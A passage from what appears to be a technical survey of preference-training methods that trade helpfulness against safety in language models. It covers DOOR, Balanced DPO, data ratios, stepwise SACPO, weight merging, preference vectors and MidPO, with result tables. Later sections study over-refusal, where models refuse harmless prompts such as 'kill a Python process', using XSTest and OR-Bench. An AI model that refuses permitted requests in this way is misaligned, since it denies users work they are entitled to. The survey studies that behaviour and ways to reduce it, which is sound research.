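where s is the safe answer and h the harmful one. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. The second unlearns the harmful answer, and its weight is 2σ(βu), where u is the change in that answer's log-probability. With β = 0.5, both terms start with a weight of 1. After the harmful answer has lost 10 nats, the unlearning term's weight is 0.013, while the refusal term's is still 1. The method, called DOOR, also trains the model to break off and refuse when an answer has already begun harmfully. A third term, with 80 per cent of the total weight, preserves general ability by training on ordinary instructions.

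Averaged over four kinds of test, attempts to elicit harmful answers from Llama-3-8B succeeded 39 per cent of the time before training, 25 per cent after DPO and 18 per cent after DOOR. A version of DOOR that gives more weight to the words that mark a refusal lowered the rate to 17 per cent. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 18 per cent after DPO, 16 per cent after DOOR and 12 per cent after the weighted version. Fine-tuning on refusals alone came close to DOOR on both models, at 22 per cent on Llama and 17 per cent on Gemma, so DOOR's unlearning term seems to add only a little. Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, fell from 53.6 to 47.8 per cent under DPO and to 50.4 per cent under DOOR.

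Balanced DPO starts from a different concern, which is that the model may fit one answer in a pair more easily than the other and memorise it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this with an estimate of mutual information, I, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each token of an answer. The loss gives each answer its own weight:

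loss = −log σ( β λ_w log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β λ_l log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) ),

with λ_w = 2 I_l^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α) and λ_l = 2 − λ_w. The answer with the higher mutual information gets the smaller weight. If the winner's is twice the loser's and α = 1.5, as in the main experiments, then λ_w is 0.52 and λ_l is 1.48. A further scaling factor restores the overall strength that the pair would have under DPO.

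For unsafe prompts, the models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe answer. Balanced DPO therefore often pushes harder against the harmful answer than towards the safe one, the imbalance DOOR aims to correct. Balanced DPO may also encourage likelihood displacement, because when λ_l is larger than λ_w, lowering both answers' log-probabilities by the same amount reduces the loss. The same change has no effect on the DPO loss.

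Even so, the method did well in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' own tests. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them with harmless prompts. The table shows the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training (%) | DPO (%) | SafeDPO (%) | Balanced DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
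| Mistral-7B | 47.1 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.6 |

Scores on school mathematics stayed within about 2 points of the starting models' scores. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so they do not show whether the gain came with more refusals of safe prompts.

An ablation on Qwen2 makes the source of the gain less certain. The separate weights alone raised DPO's score from 84.0 to 85.3 per cent, the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.6, and the two together raised it to 92.0. But when both weights are 1, the scaling factor is also 1 and the method is plain DPO. Unless the run with the factor alone still used unequal weights inside the factor, it was identical to DPO and its 2.6-point gain was due to chance. Chance could then also explain much of the smaller gains.

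## Data proportions, order of training and merged weights

Developers can also shift the balance between helpfulness and safety without changing the loss. They can adjust how many preference pairs of each kind they train on, which kind they train on first, or how they merge the weights of separately trained models.

### What a mixing ratio does to the loss

Suppose each training step draws a helpfulness pair with probability γ and a safety pair with probability 1 − γ. The average gradient is then

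γ × (gradient of the helpfulness loss) + (1 − γ) × (gradient of the safety loss),

which is the gradient of a single weighted loss, γ L_help + (1 − γ) L_safe. If a developer shuffles 90,000 helpfulness pairs together with 10,000 safety pairs, γ is 0.9, whether or not anyone meant to choose a weight.

The ratio sets how often each kind of pair appears, but not how much each pair contributes to the gradient, because a pair's gradient weight shrinks as its gap grows. With β = 0.1, if the helpfulness pairs have reached a gap of 30 nats, each has a weight of 0.047, while safety pairs still at zero each have a weight of 0.5. In the 90:10 mixture, the safety pairs then supply 54 per cent of the total weight.

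What the ratio does to the optimum depends on whether the two goals meet on the same pair. Take one safe and one unsafe answer to a prompt, and suppose a fraction p of the labels prefer the safe one. If g is the gap of the safe answer over the unsafe one, the average loss has the slope β(σ(βg) − p), which is zero when

β g = log( p / (1 − p) ).

With β = 0.1, the best gap is 0 nats at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0.6, 22 at p = 0.9 and 46 at p = 0.99. If the helpfulness label always favours the unsafe answer and the safety label always favours the safe one, then p = 1 − γ and the mixing ratio sets the target directly. Cancelling a 1,000-to-1 preference for complying takes a gap of 6.9 nats, which requires about two thirds of the labels to favour the refusal.

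*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports the pattern this formula predicts. In DPO runs on GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with conflicting preferences, the scaled gap grew for pairs labelled with the majority's preference, but was negative and kept falling for pairs labelled with the minority's preference.

When the helpfulness pairs and the safety pairs come from different prompts, nothing in the loss sets them against each other. Both gaps can grow without limit, and the optimum is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The goals can then conflict only through the parameters they share. A small step of size ε on a helpfulness pair changes the gap of a safety pair by about

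ε β σ(−β g_help) × (gradient of g_help · gradient of g_safe).

If the dot product is negative, learning to answer one prompt undoes some of the learning to refuse another. Its sign and size depend on the model and the data, so only experiments can show which ratio works. Models trained with DPO and IPO on BFPO's half-and-half mixture differed by 50 percentage points in their share of harmless answers, so even a fixed ratio can lead to very different models.

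### How much safety data, and what kind

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of safety data while holding the general data at about 260,000 examples. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B and used GPT-4 to judge safety. They took 3,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Bal-Safe is their own set of 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app. General ability is the mean score on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

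| Model and training | Safety examples | Safe on WildChat (%) | Safe on Bal-Safe (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0 | 80.6 | 53.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama, DPO | 20,000 | 90.3 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama, DPO | 60,000 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama, selected data and masked DPO | 14,000 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 67.9 |
| Qwen, before training | 0 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen, DPO | 20,000 | 84.7 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
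| Qwen, DPO | 60,000 | 90.5 | 76.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, selected data and masked DPO | 14,000 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 80.4 |

The first 20,000 safety examples, about 7 per cent of the mixture, barely reduced general ability. Raising the number to 60,000, or 19 per cent, lowered it by 7 to 8 points. Tan and colleagues argue that more safety data does not reliably make a model safer and instead makes it refuse too much. Their table supports only part of this, because safety rose with each increase, though by less the second time, and tests of knowledge and reasoning don't measure refusals.

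In one study, sorting the training data into three kinds gave better results with less data. Explicit data contain a harmful fact or term but no bad intent. Implicit data have a bad intent but no harmful term, and mixed data have both. The distinction matters because a model needs knowledge to recognise a harmful term. For example, acetomorphine is another name for heroin, but a model can easily confuse it with the painkiller acetaminophen.

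They fixed the implicit data at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and raised the explicit data from zero to 100,000. Adding explicit examples at first improved safety on both explicit and implicit prompts, but later only on explicit ones. Increasing the implicit examples beyond 3,000 added little. Their final set has 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed examples. The ratios they recommend total 5 to 8 safety examples for every 100 general ones.

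The results in the 14,000-example rows cannot be attributed to the selected data alone, because those models also used a modified DPO loss, which masks the gradient so that training concentrates on the segments that matter most for safety. The gain over ordinary DPO is also much larger on Bal-Safe, which Tan and colleagues built and have not released, than on WildChat. And the selected data did not make up for missing knowledge. On explicit prompts, the Qwen model was safe only 73 per cent of the time, rising to 90 per cent when it could look up information and check its own answers.

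### Recent sweeps of the ratio

The more detailed sweeps use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so they provide less evidence about DPO. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on mixtures of helpful answers and refusals. They measured refusals on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written Arabic prompts. Training on refusals alone made every model refuse more than 80 per cent of the harmless prompts within 30 steps.

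Adding helpful answers fixed most of this, but the right amount varied by model. When ALLaM-7B was trained on data with 30 per cent refusals, it refused 94.7 per cent of harmful prompts and 28.1 per cent of harmless ones. With 5 per cent refusals it was almost as safe, refusing 92.4 per cent of harmful prompts, and it refused only 17.7 per cent of harmless ones. Fanar-1-9B, also trained with 5 per cent refusals, refused only 79 per cent of harmful prompts. It needed 20 per cent to reach 90 per cent, and it then refused 14 per cent of harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues did not equalise the amount of training across these runs, and they warn against applying one model's ratio to another.

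They also ran DPO on the fine-tuned models, with 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful prompts. The preference pairs favoured a helpful answer over a refusal on the harmless prompts, and a refusal over a harmful answer on the harmful ones. ALLaM and the two Qwen models then refused fewer prompts of both kinds. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate, for example, fell from 92.4 to 89.5 per cent on harmful prompts and from 18.6 to 13.7 per cent on harmless ones. The same mixture moved Llama-3-8B the other way along the trade-off, raising its refusal rate from 92.8 to 96.2 per cent on harmful prompts and from 22.0 to 31.3 per cent on harmless ones.

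Other sweeps show the same trend. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, and found that more general data preserved ability but reduced the gain in safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model that refused too many harmless requests until its developers restored the proportion of general data. The developers' scan from 10 to 60 per cent general data used only one training run and at most 34 test prompts of each kind per setting, too little to identify the best ratio. The training method may matter as much as the mixture. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its method, in which a model learns from its own outputs, was insensitive to the amount of data.

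### Training for one goal, then the other

Instead of mixing the pairs, a developer can train on one kind and then on the other. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, show that this can reach the same ideal model as optimising both goals at once. Their method, SACPO, starts from the same constrained problem as Safe RLHF and Constrained DPO, so for the right multiplier λ the ideal model is again

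π_opt ∝ π_ref × exp( (r + λs) / β ) = [ π_ref × exp(r/β) ] × exp( λs/β ),

where r is the helpfulness reward and s the safety score. The expression in square brackets is, up to a constant, the ideal model for helpfulness alone. The remaining factor has the form of another DPO solution, with s as the reward, the helpful model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. One can therefore run DPO on helpfulness pairs, freeze the result as the new reference model, and run DPO again on safety pairs with

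loss = −log σ( (β/λ) g₂ ),

where g₂ is the log-ratio gap measured against the helpful model.

The order of the two stages should not matter, because their exponential factors multiply to the same product either way. Suppose the compliant answer scores 1 higher than the refusal on helpfulness, and the refusal scores 2 higher on safety. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the helpfulness stage shifts the log-probability gap between them 10 nats towards compliance, and the safety stage shifts it 20 nats towards refusal. In either order, the model ends 10 nats closer to refusing than it began. Halving β/λ to 0.05 would double the safety stage's shift to 40 nats.

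Even in theory, mixing the labels has a different optimum from training in stages. Training in stages adds the two log-odds, whereas mixing averages the proportions of labels that favour the refusal and then takes the log-odds. In this example, 27 per cent of helpfulness labels and 88 per cent of safety labels favour the refusal, so an even mixture has 57.5 per cent in favour, for which the best gap is only 3 nats.

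The proof assumes that each stage reaches its ideal model, but DPO has no finite optimum when each pair has only one label. The second stage also contains no pairs for the first goal, so only the weak constraint that β places on drift from the new reference model preserves what the model learned in the first stage.

### What happened when the order changed

Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF for helpfulness and then safety, and also in the reverse order. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to elicit harm. The first stage used a β of 0.1 when training for helpfulness and 0.01 when training for safety. The table lists win rates for four values of β in the second stage.

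| Training | Second-stage β | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Harmlessness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first round | – | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| Helpfulness only | – | 79.2 | 49.0 |
| Safety only | – | 60.5 | 81.1 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 73.1 | 57.2 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.05 | 72.2 | 69.7 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.025 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.01 | 62.7 | 79.3 |
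| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.1 | 67.2 | 80.7 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.05 | 67.2 | 73.8 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.025 | 63.8 | 76.1 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.01 | 42.8 | 69.6 |

When helpfulness was trained first, lowering the second-stage β from 0.1 to 0.025 raised harmlessness (by 23 points) and reduced helpfulness (by 5), as the theory predicts. Lowering β further to 0.01 reduced helpfulness by another 6 points with no gain in harmlessness. The result is close to that of the model trained on safety alone, so at this β the second stage erased most of what the first had added.

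When safety training came first, lowering β reduced the final model's helpfulness from 67.2 to 42.8 per cent, below the level of the starting model, although a smaller β should have made it more helpful. Harmlessness also fell, which looks like damage from excessive training rather than a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Cherednichenko and Klypa also saw the quality of a DPO model collapse at β = 0.01.

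Wachi and colleagues conclude that the order of training makes little difference in general, with an unexplained exception at β = 0.01. But the theory predicts equal results only when each goal has the same β in both orders, and only one pair of runs meets that condition, with β = 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. Training for helpfulness first gave win rates of 62.7 and 79.3 per cent, and training for safety first gave 67.2 and 80.7 per cent. (The published table labels the safety-first run 0.05, which repeats the row above it, but the list of settings suggests 0.1.) With so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so these two results are compatible with the theory. The poor run at β = 0.01 has no counterpart in the other order, so it is not evidence against the theory.

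Most of the two-stage models were more helpful than the first-round Safe RLHF model, which used the same data, and many were also safer. Both stages together took about two hours on eight A100 GPUs. The two datasets do not have to share prompts, and each stage can use a different method. Wachi and colleagues tried KTO, which needs only each answer labelled good or bad. Using KTO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety worked well, with win rates of 72.5 per cent for helpfulness and 78.9 per cent for harmlessness at a second-stage β of 0.025. The harmlessness win rate never rose above 53 per cent when DPO came first and KTO was used for safety.

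A weak first stage can make the final model less helpful. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* describes a related method, PD-DPO, in which a model trained for helpfulness supplies the reward information for the safety stage. Its ablation trained that first model on smaller and smaller shares of about 27,000 helpfulness pairs, and the final model became less helpful with each reduction.

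Zbib and colleagues compared four ways of ordering examples within a single training run: harmless prompts first, refusals first, the two interleaved, and random order. Random order was best in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would give with four options. The software also reshuffled the files by default, so the experiment could not have reliably detected an effect of order.

### Interpolating between two models

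SACPO needs a new second stage for every value of λ. Wachi and colleagues avoid this with P-SACPO, which trains the second stage once with a deliberately strong emphasis on safety and then averages the parameters of the two models:

θ = q × θ_(helpful, then safe) + (1 − q) × θ_(helpful).

At q = 0 the merged model is the helpful model, and at q = 1 it is the model after both stages. Values in between might act like intermediate values of λ. In theory, the log-probabilities of the two models differ by λs/β plus a constant for each prompt. If log-probabilities changed linearly with the parameters, moving a fraction q of the way would change them by qλs/β, which gives the ideal model for a multiplier of qλ. Real networks are not linear, but the approximation can be good when both models are close to a common starting point.

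| Merged model | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Harmlessness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P-SACPO, q = 0.25 | 79.8 | 54.5 |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.5 | 78.7 | 65.1 |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.75 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Helpful-only and safe-only models, most helpful mixture | 81.6 | 58.8 |
| Helpful-only and safe-only models, middle mixture | 75.9 | 61.7 |
| Helpful-only and safe-only models, safest mixture | 69.4 | 69.0 |

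The model at q = 0.75 is almost as helpful as the one trained on helpfulness alone and nearly as safe as the best two-stage models. It scores 4 points lower on harmlessness than the two-stage model at β = 0.025, but 8 points higher on helpfulness. Averaging may also undo some of the damage from a second stage at β = 0.01.

The last three rows come from a simpler method that averages the weights of a helpful model and a safe model trained separately from the same starting model. Wachi and colleagues conclude that P-SACPO does better. That holds against the two safer mixtures, but the most helpful mixture scores higher than P-SACPO at q = 0.25 on both measures, by margins within the sampling error.

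The practical advantage of either kind of merging is that one set of training runs yields a range of models. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that combining separately trained DPO updates produced a range of trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity, whereas DPO on mixed data produced one trade-off per run.

### Preference vectors

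Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train an opposite for each model before merging. From one starting model, they use DPO to train a helpful model and a harmless model, then swap the winner and loser in every pair to train an unhelpful model and a harmful one. Subtracting the parameters of each opposite gives two preference vectors:

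φ_help = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful, and φ_safe = θ_harmless − θ_harmful.

The final model is

θ = θ_start + η_help φ_help + η_safe φ_safe.

The developer can change the factors η_help and η_safe in seconds, without a GPU. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues varied both from −1 to 1, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores changed smoothly in the expected directions. They have no rule for choosing the factors other than testing several values on a validation set, where 1 worked best.

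The next table compares this method with four others, all used to train the same model on PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o scored the answers, and higher scores are better. Refusals were measured on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless factual questions. Reward Soup trains one model per goal by reinforcement learning and averages their weights. "Safe-first DPO" chooses the preferred answer in each pair by helpfulness if both answers are safe and by harmlessness otherwise.

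| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused (%) | Training time (hours, 8 H100 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 | 31 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 | 19 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Safe-first DPO | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 | 4 |

Models merged with preference vectors are nearly as harmless as those trained with reinforcement learning, refuse half as often, and take about a fifth of Safe RLHF's training time. The method needs four DPO runs, so it takes four times as long as a single run. Human raters gave similar results. The merged model won 77.5 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness, far more than any rival, and 52.2 per cent on harmlessness, behind Reward Soup (58.6) and Safe RLHF (55.0). The low refusal rate did not fully carry over to the other models. Llama-3.2-3B refused 16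 per cent of the harmless questions and Mistral-7B refused 26 per cent.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the opposites help by also merging only the helpful and harmless models' changes from the starting model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a trained scorer rated the result 1.27 for harmlessness and 1.45 for helpfulness, against 3.25 and 2.00 with the full vectors. They take this as evidence that the opposites add information, but the test doesn't account for vector length. The changes that produce the helpful and unhelpful models point in roughly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.71), so if they are equally large, subtracting one from the other gives a vector about 1.85 times as long as either. The full vectors therefore change the model much more at the same η, and a fair comparison would have raised η for the shorter ones.

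Training a separate model for each goal keeps the two from interfering during training, but it can't remove a conflict in the labels. If the helpfulness and harmlessness labels were opposite on every pair, the harmless model would be the same as the unhelpful one, φ_safe would equal −φ_help, and merging them with equal factors would give back the starting model. Li and colleagues came close to this when they averaged two models trained on data with 90 per cent conflicts. Interference also grows with the number of goals. When Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and supportive counselling to Llama-3.2-3B, the helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67, although both stayed above the starting model's scores.

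### Choosing the weights for each prompt

A merged model uses the same merging weights for every prompt, whether the user asks for a recipe or for instructions to build a bomb. *MidPO* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses weights that depend on the input. It trains a safety expert and a helpfulness expert, each a small set of additional parameters on top of Alpaca-7B. A router, made of two small networks in each layer, uses the model's internal state at every token to set how strongly each expert contributes.

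They train each expert with DPO plus a margin from a scorer trained for that expert's goal. To train the router, they freeze everything else and run DPO on relabelled pairs. If the safety scorer rates the more helpful answer as safe, that answer stays the winner. Otherwise they reverse the pair, so the less helpful answer wins even when both are unsafe.

Averaged over three sets of prompts and two evaluators, MidPO beat the starting model in 86.2 per cent of comparisons for safety and 63.1 per cent for helpfulness. Safe RLHF did so in 79.2 and 51.3 per cent, and MODPO in 62.5 and 51.9 per cent. The scorers that supplied the margins also served as one of the two evaluators, which favours MidPO, but the other evaluator, GPT-4o, ranked the three methods in the same order for safety on every set.

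Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the method and measured win rates on Do-Not-Answer, a set of risky questions. Replacing the router with fixed weights of 0.5 lowered the win rate by 19 points on safety and 14 on helpfulness. The weights therefore matter, but the experiment doesn't show that they must vary, because it tried only one fixed setting. Another variant dropped both the experts and the router and ran ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs. It came within 4 points of MidPO on safety and 3 on helpfulness, so much of the benefit may come from the relabelling, which resembles SafeDPO's swap.

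MidPO's experts and router are fairly quick to train, but the model still needs them whenever it generates an answer. Training took about an hour for the experts and about eight hours for the router on three RTX A6000 GPUs. The router adds 722 million parameters, or 10.7 per cent, and an average answer took 2.55 seconds, compared with 2.06 for Safe RLHF. Qi and colleagues also report a human evaluation that favours MidPO, but all six of its win rates match, to the first decimal place, those from a DeepSeek-V3 judge on a different set of prompts. One of the two tables is probably a copying error, so the human result should carry little weight until they correct it.

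## Why safety pairs teach models to refuse harmless requests

Several of the methods above made models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. This can happen even when every label is correct. In a typical safety pair, the prompt contains alarming words, the preferred response is a refusal or a warning, and the rejected response provides what was requested. A model can lower the loss on such pairs either by learning to recognise harmful intent or by linking the alarming words to a stock refusal. The loss does not favour either solution, because none of these pairs has a harmless prompt with a refusal as the rejected response.

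### How refusal spreads from one prompt to another

Let m(x) be the log-odds of refusing prompt x against answering it. A small DPO step of size ε on a harmful prompt x changes the same log-odds on a harmless prompt x′ by about

ε β σ(−βg) × ( gradient of m(x) · gradient of m(x′) ).

If refusing x and refusing x′ depend on much the same parameters, the dot product is positive, and training the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

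A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose training can raise the log-odds of refusal by *a* when the prompt contains an alarming word and by *b* when its intent is harmful. Every safety prompt has both features, so *a* and *b* receive the same gradient and grow equally. Once training has raised the log-odds of refusal on these prompts by 20 nats, *a* and *b* are each 10. A harmless question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) contains the alarming word, so its log-odds of refusal rise by 10 nats. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to answer as to refuse, the trained model is about 22 times as likely to refuse as to answer.

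General helpfulness pairs don't correct this, because their prompts have neither feature and leave a unchanged. A pair does correct it if the prompt has the alarming word without the intent and the winner is the helpful answer. This lowers a, so b must then account for the refusals.

Experiments with real models fit this account. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts but keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. A Llama 3 model without safeguards refused 3.6 per cent of these cleaned prompts, and all of them after supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone. When ordinary instructions had 80 per cent of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71 per cent. The rate fell to 45 per cent for loose rewordings that dropped some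 of the original details, so the model refused more often when prompts stayed closer to the harmful training data.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured the gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from different harmful prompts were very similar, so their effects add up. They also aligned more closely with the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike than with the gradient for answering it. Adding look-alikes with correct, helpful answers to the training data may therefore not prevent over-refusal if the gradients from harmful prompts are stronger. Over-refusal can also extend to ordinary prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B during safety training and found that the model's probability of refusing a normal prompt rose to about 10 per cent before training ended.

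Xue et al. and Chen et al. used supervised fine-tuning, which only makes refusals more likely. DPO also makes compliance less likely, and that effect can spread to harmless prompts.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. The questions fall into ten types of 25 each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. Small edits turn the safe questions into 200 unsafe ones, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The unsafe questions are meant to expose models that answer everything, and Röttger and colleagues do not regard them as a full safety test.

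In the original study, three of the authors labelled the answers by hand. A full refusal declines the question or offers only an alternative, while a partial refusal mixes refusing and answering. Any direct attempt to answer, however poor, counts as compliance, so a model can score perfectly on the safe prompts without being useful.

Röttger and colleagues also tried two automatic methods of detecting refusals: searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and having GPT-4 classify the answer. For a Llama 2 model, the combined refusal rate was 59.6 per cent by human labels, 48.4 by phrase matching and 36.0 by GPT-4. GPT-4 missed most of the partial refusals. Phrase matching misses some refusals and wrongly counts other replies as refusals, including a sympathetic one about a dead hamster that began with "I'm sorry". All three methods ranked the five models tested in the same order, so they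 are more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often each one refuses.

A classifier trained to detect harm cannot replace any of these methods. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal to answer a harmless question contains nothing harmful, so the classifier would correctly label it safe.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words regardless of their meaning in context. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data. They also warn that XSTest can reveal a specific weakness in a model that fails it, but that passing proves little because the questions are short, simple and in English, with no earlier conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds 30 multi-turn scenarios to cover part of what XSTest leaves out.

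### OR-Bench

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts that sound harmful but are not. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and then rewrote each one into five such prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they rejected one, another model answered it, and the prompt stayed in the set if the answer was safe. The final set has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts as a check on models that answer everything. That check matters because models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models.

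Cui and colleagues detect refusals by keywords on the full set and with GPT-4 on the two smaller ones. On samples from two models, the methods differed by 2.4 and 1.2 per cent. The keyword list works only in English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) compiled French and German lists from the models' refusals.

Some of the prompts are probably harmful. The three moderators passed as safe 16 per cent of the prompts that experts had labelled harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before moderation, 1.8 per cent of those that passed would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,400 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. The hard subset consists of prompts that models refused, so it probably has a higher share of harmful prompts than the full set, and a model loses points for rightly refusing them. Cui and colleagues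 acknowledge that models that helped to select the subset also look worse on it than they would on new prompts.

The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the test. *FalseReject* (2025) ran the same eight models on several tests, and they refused an average of 12.1 per cent of the prompts on XSTest, 6.2 per cent on OR-Bench and 40.7 per cent on its own set. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) also found much higher rates when it selected prompts close to the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse. Over-refusal rates are therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but they don't show how often users meet a needless refusal.

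### SafeDPO on XSTest

Kim and colleagues compared seven 7-billion-parameter models on XSTest and counted full and partial refusals together. The harmless ratio here covers only the unsafe prompts.

| Training | Safe prompts refused (%) | Harmless ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO on helpfulness, safe winners only (DPO-SafeBetter) | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| P-SACPO | 1.2 | 84.5 |
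| SACPO | 2.4 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4 | 81.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

The refusal rates of Safe RLHF, SACPO, P-SACPO and DPO on harmlessness are hard to distinguish, since they correspond to between 3 and 10 of the 250 safe prompts. SafeDPO refused 31, which is 21 more than DPO on harmlessness, but it also gave harmless responses to 37 more unsafe prompts. P-SACPO's result shows that a model can become much safer than one trained on helpfulness while refusing almost none of these safe prompts.

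Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's caution to its hard constraint, which aims to rule out every unsafe answer. They expect a model trained this way to be careful when a harmless prompt resembles an unsafe one, whereas limiting only the average harmfulness of answers would allow some risky ones and so could reduce needless refusals.

SafeDPO's constraint rules out only unsafe answers, and an explanation of how to kill an opponent in a video game is safe. Under SafeDPO's theory, the ideal model would still prefer that explanation to a refusal if annotators found it more helpful. The constraint could directly cause over-refusal only if the safety labels were wrong. Over-refusal doesn't require a hard constraint either, since Cherednichenko and Klypa found that ordinary DPO also increased it.

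A shortage of harmless look-alikes in the training data better explains why safety training affects these prompts at all. The shortage alone cannot explain why the methods differ, because they were all trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The size of the updates could explain those differences, since SafeDPO's margin probably pushed many gaps past 54 nats. In the toy model above, a 54-nat gap would move a harmless look-alike 27 nats towards refusal.

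Training a model with SafeDPO at Δ = 0 and testing it on XSTest would help separate these explanations. The margin leaves the optimum unchanged, so if the model refused fewer safe prompts without the margin, the hard constraint could not be the reason. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, while keeping Δ = 10, would test the effect of the data.

### Safe answers in the model's own style

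Another possible remedy is to replace stock refusals with safe answers to the particular request. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are poor training targets because they hardly depend on the prompt. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful prompts began with the same five words. When they fine-tuned a model to give one fixed refusal, it learned the refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence. It could reproduce either almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps. The gradient from the fixed refusal was also about eight times as large as that from a natural, prompt-specific answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a stock refusal quickly but also lose it easily in later training.

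NEST builds DPO pairs from the starting model's own answers. The model generates 50 answers to each prompt, and trained models score each one with a reward r and a cost c (negative for a safe answer). The winner is the safe answer with the lowest product r × c. For example, an answer with reward 4 and cost −3 has a product of −12, so it beats a curt refusal with reward 1 and cost −8, whose product is −8. The loser is the most harmful answer or, if none is harmful, an unhelpful one, which can be a needless refusal. If none of the answers is safe, NEST drops the prompt.

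Zhang and colleagues compared NEST with ordinary safe–unsafe pairs on three 7-billion-parameter models, using 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca's ordinary instructions to see how much of their safety remained. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench.

| Model | Preference pairs | After DPO (%) | After further fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
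| Mistral-7B | Dataset's own | 0.1 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 0.2 | 71.3 |
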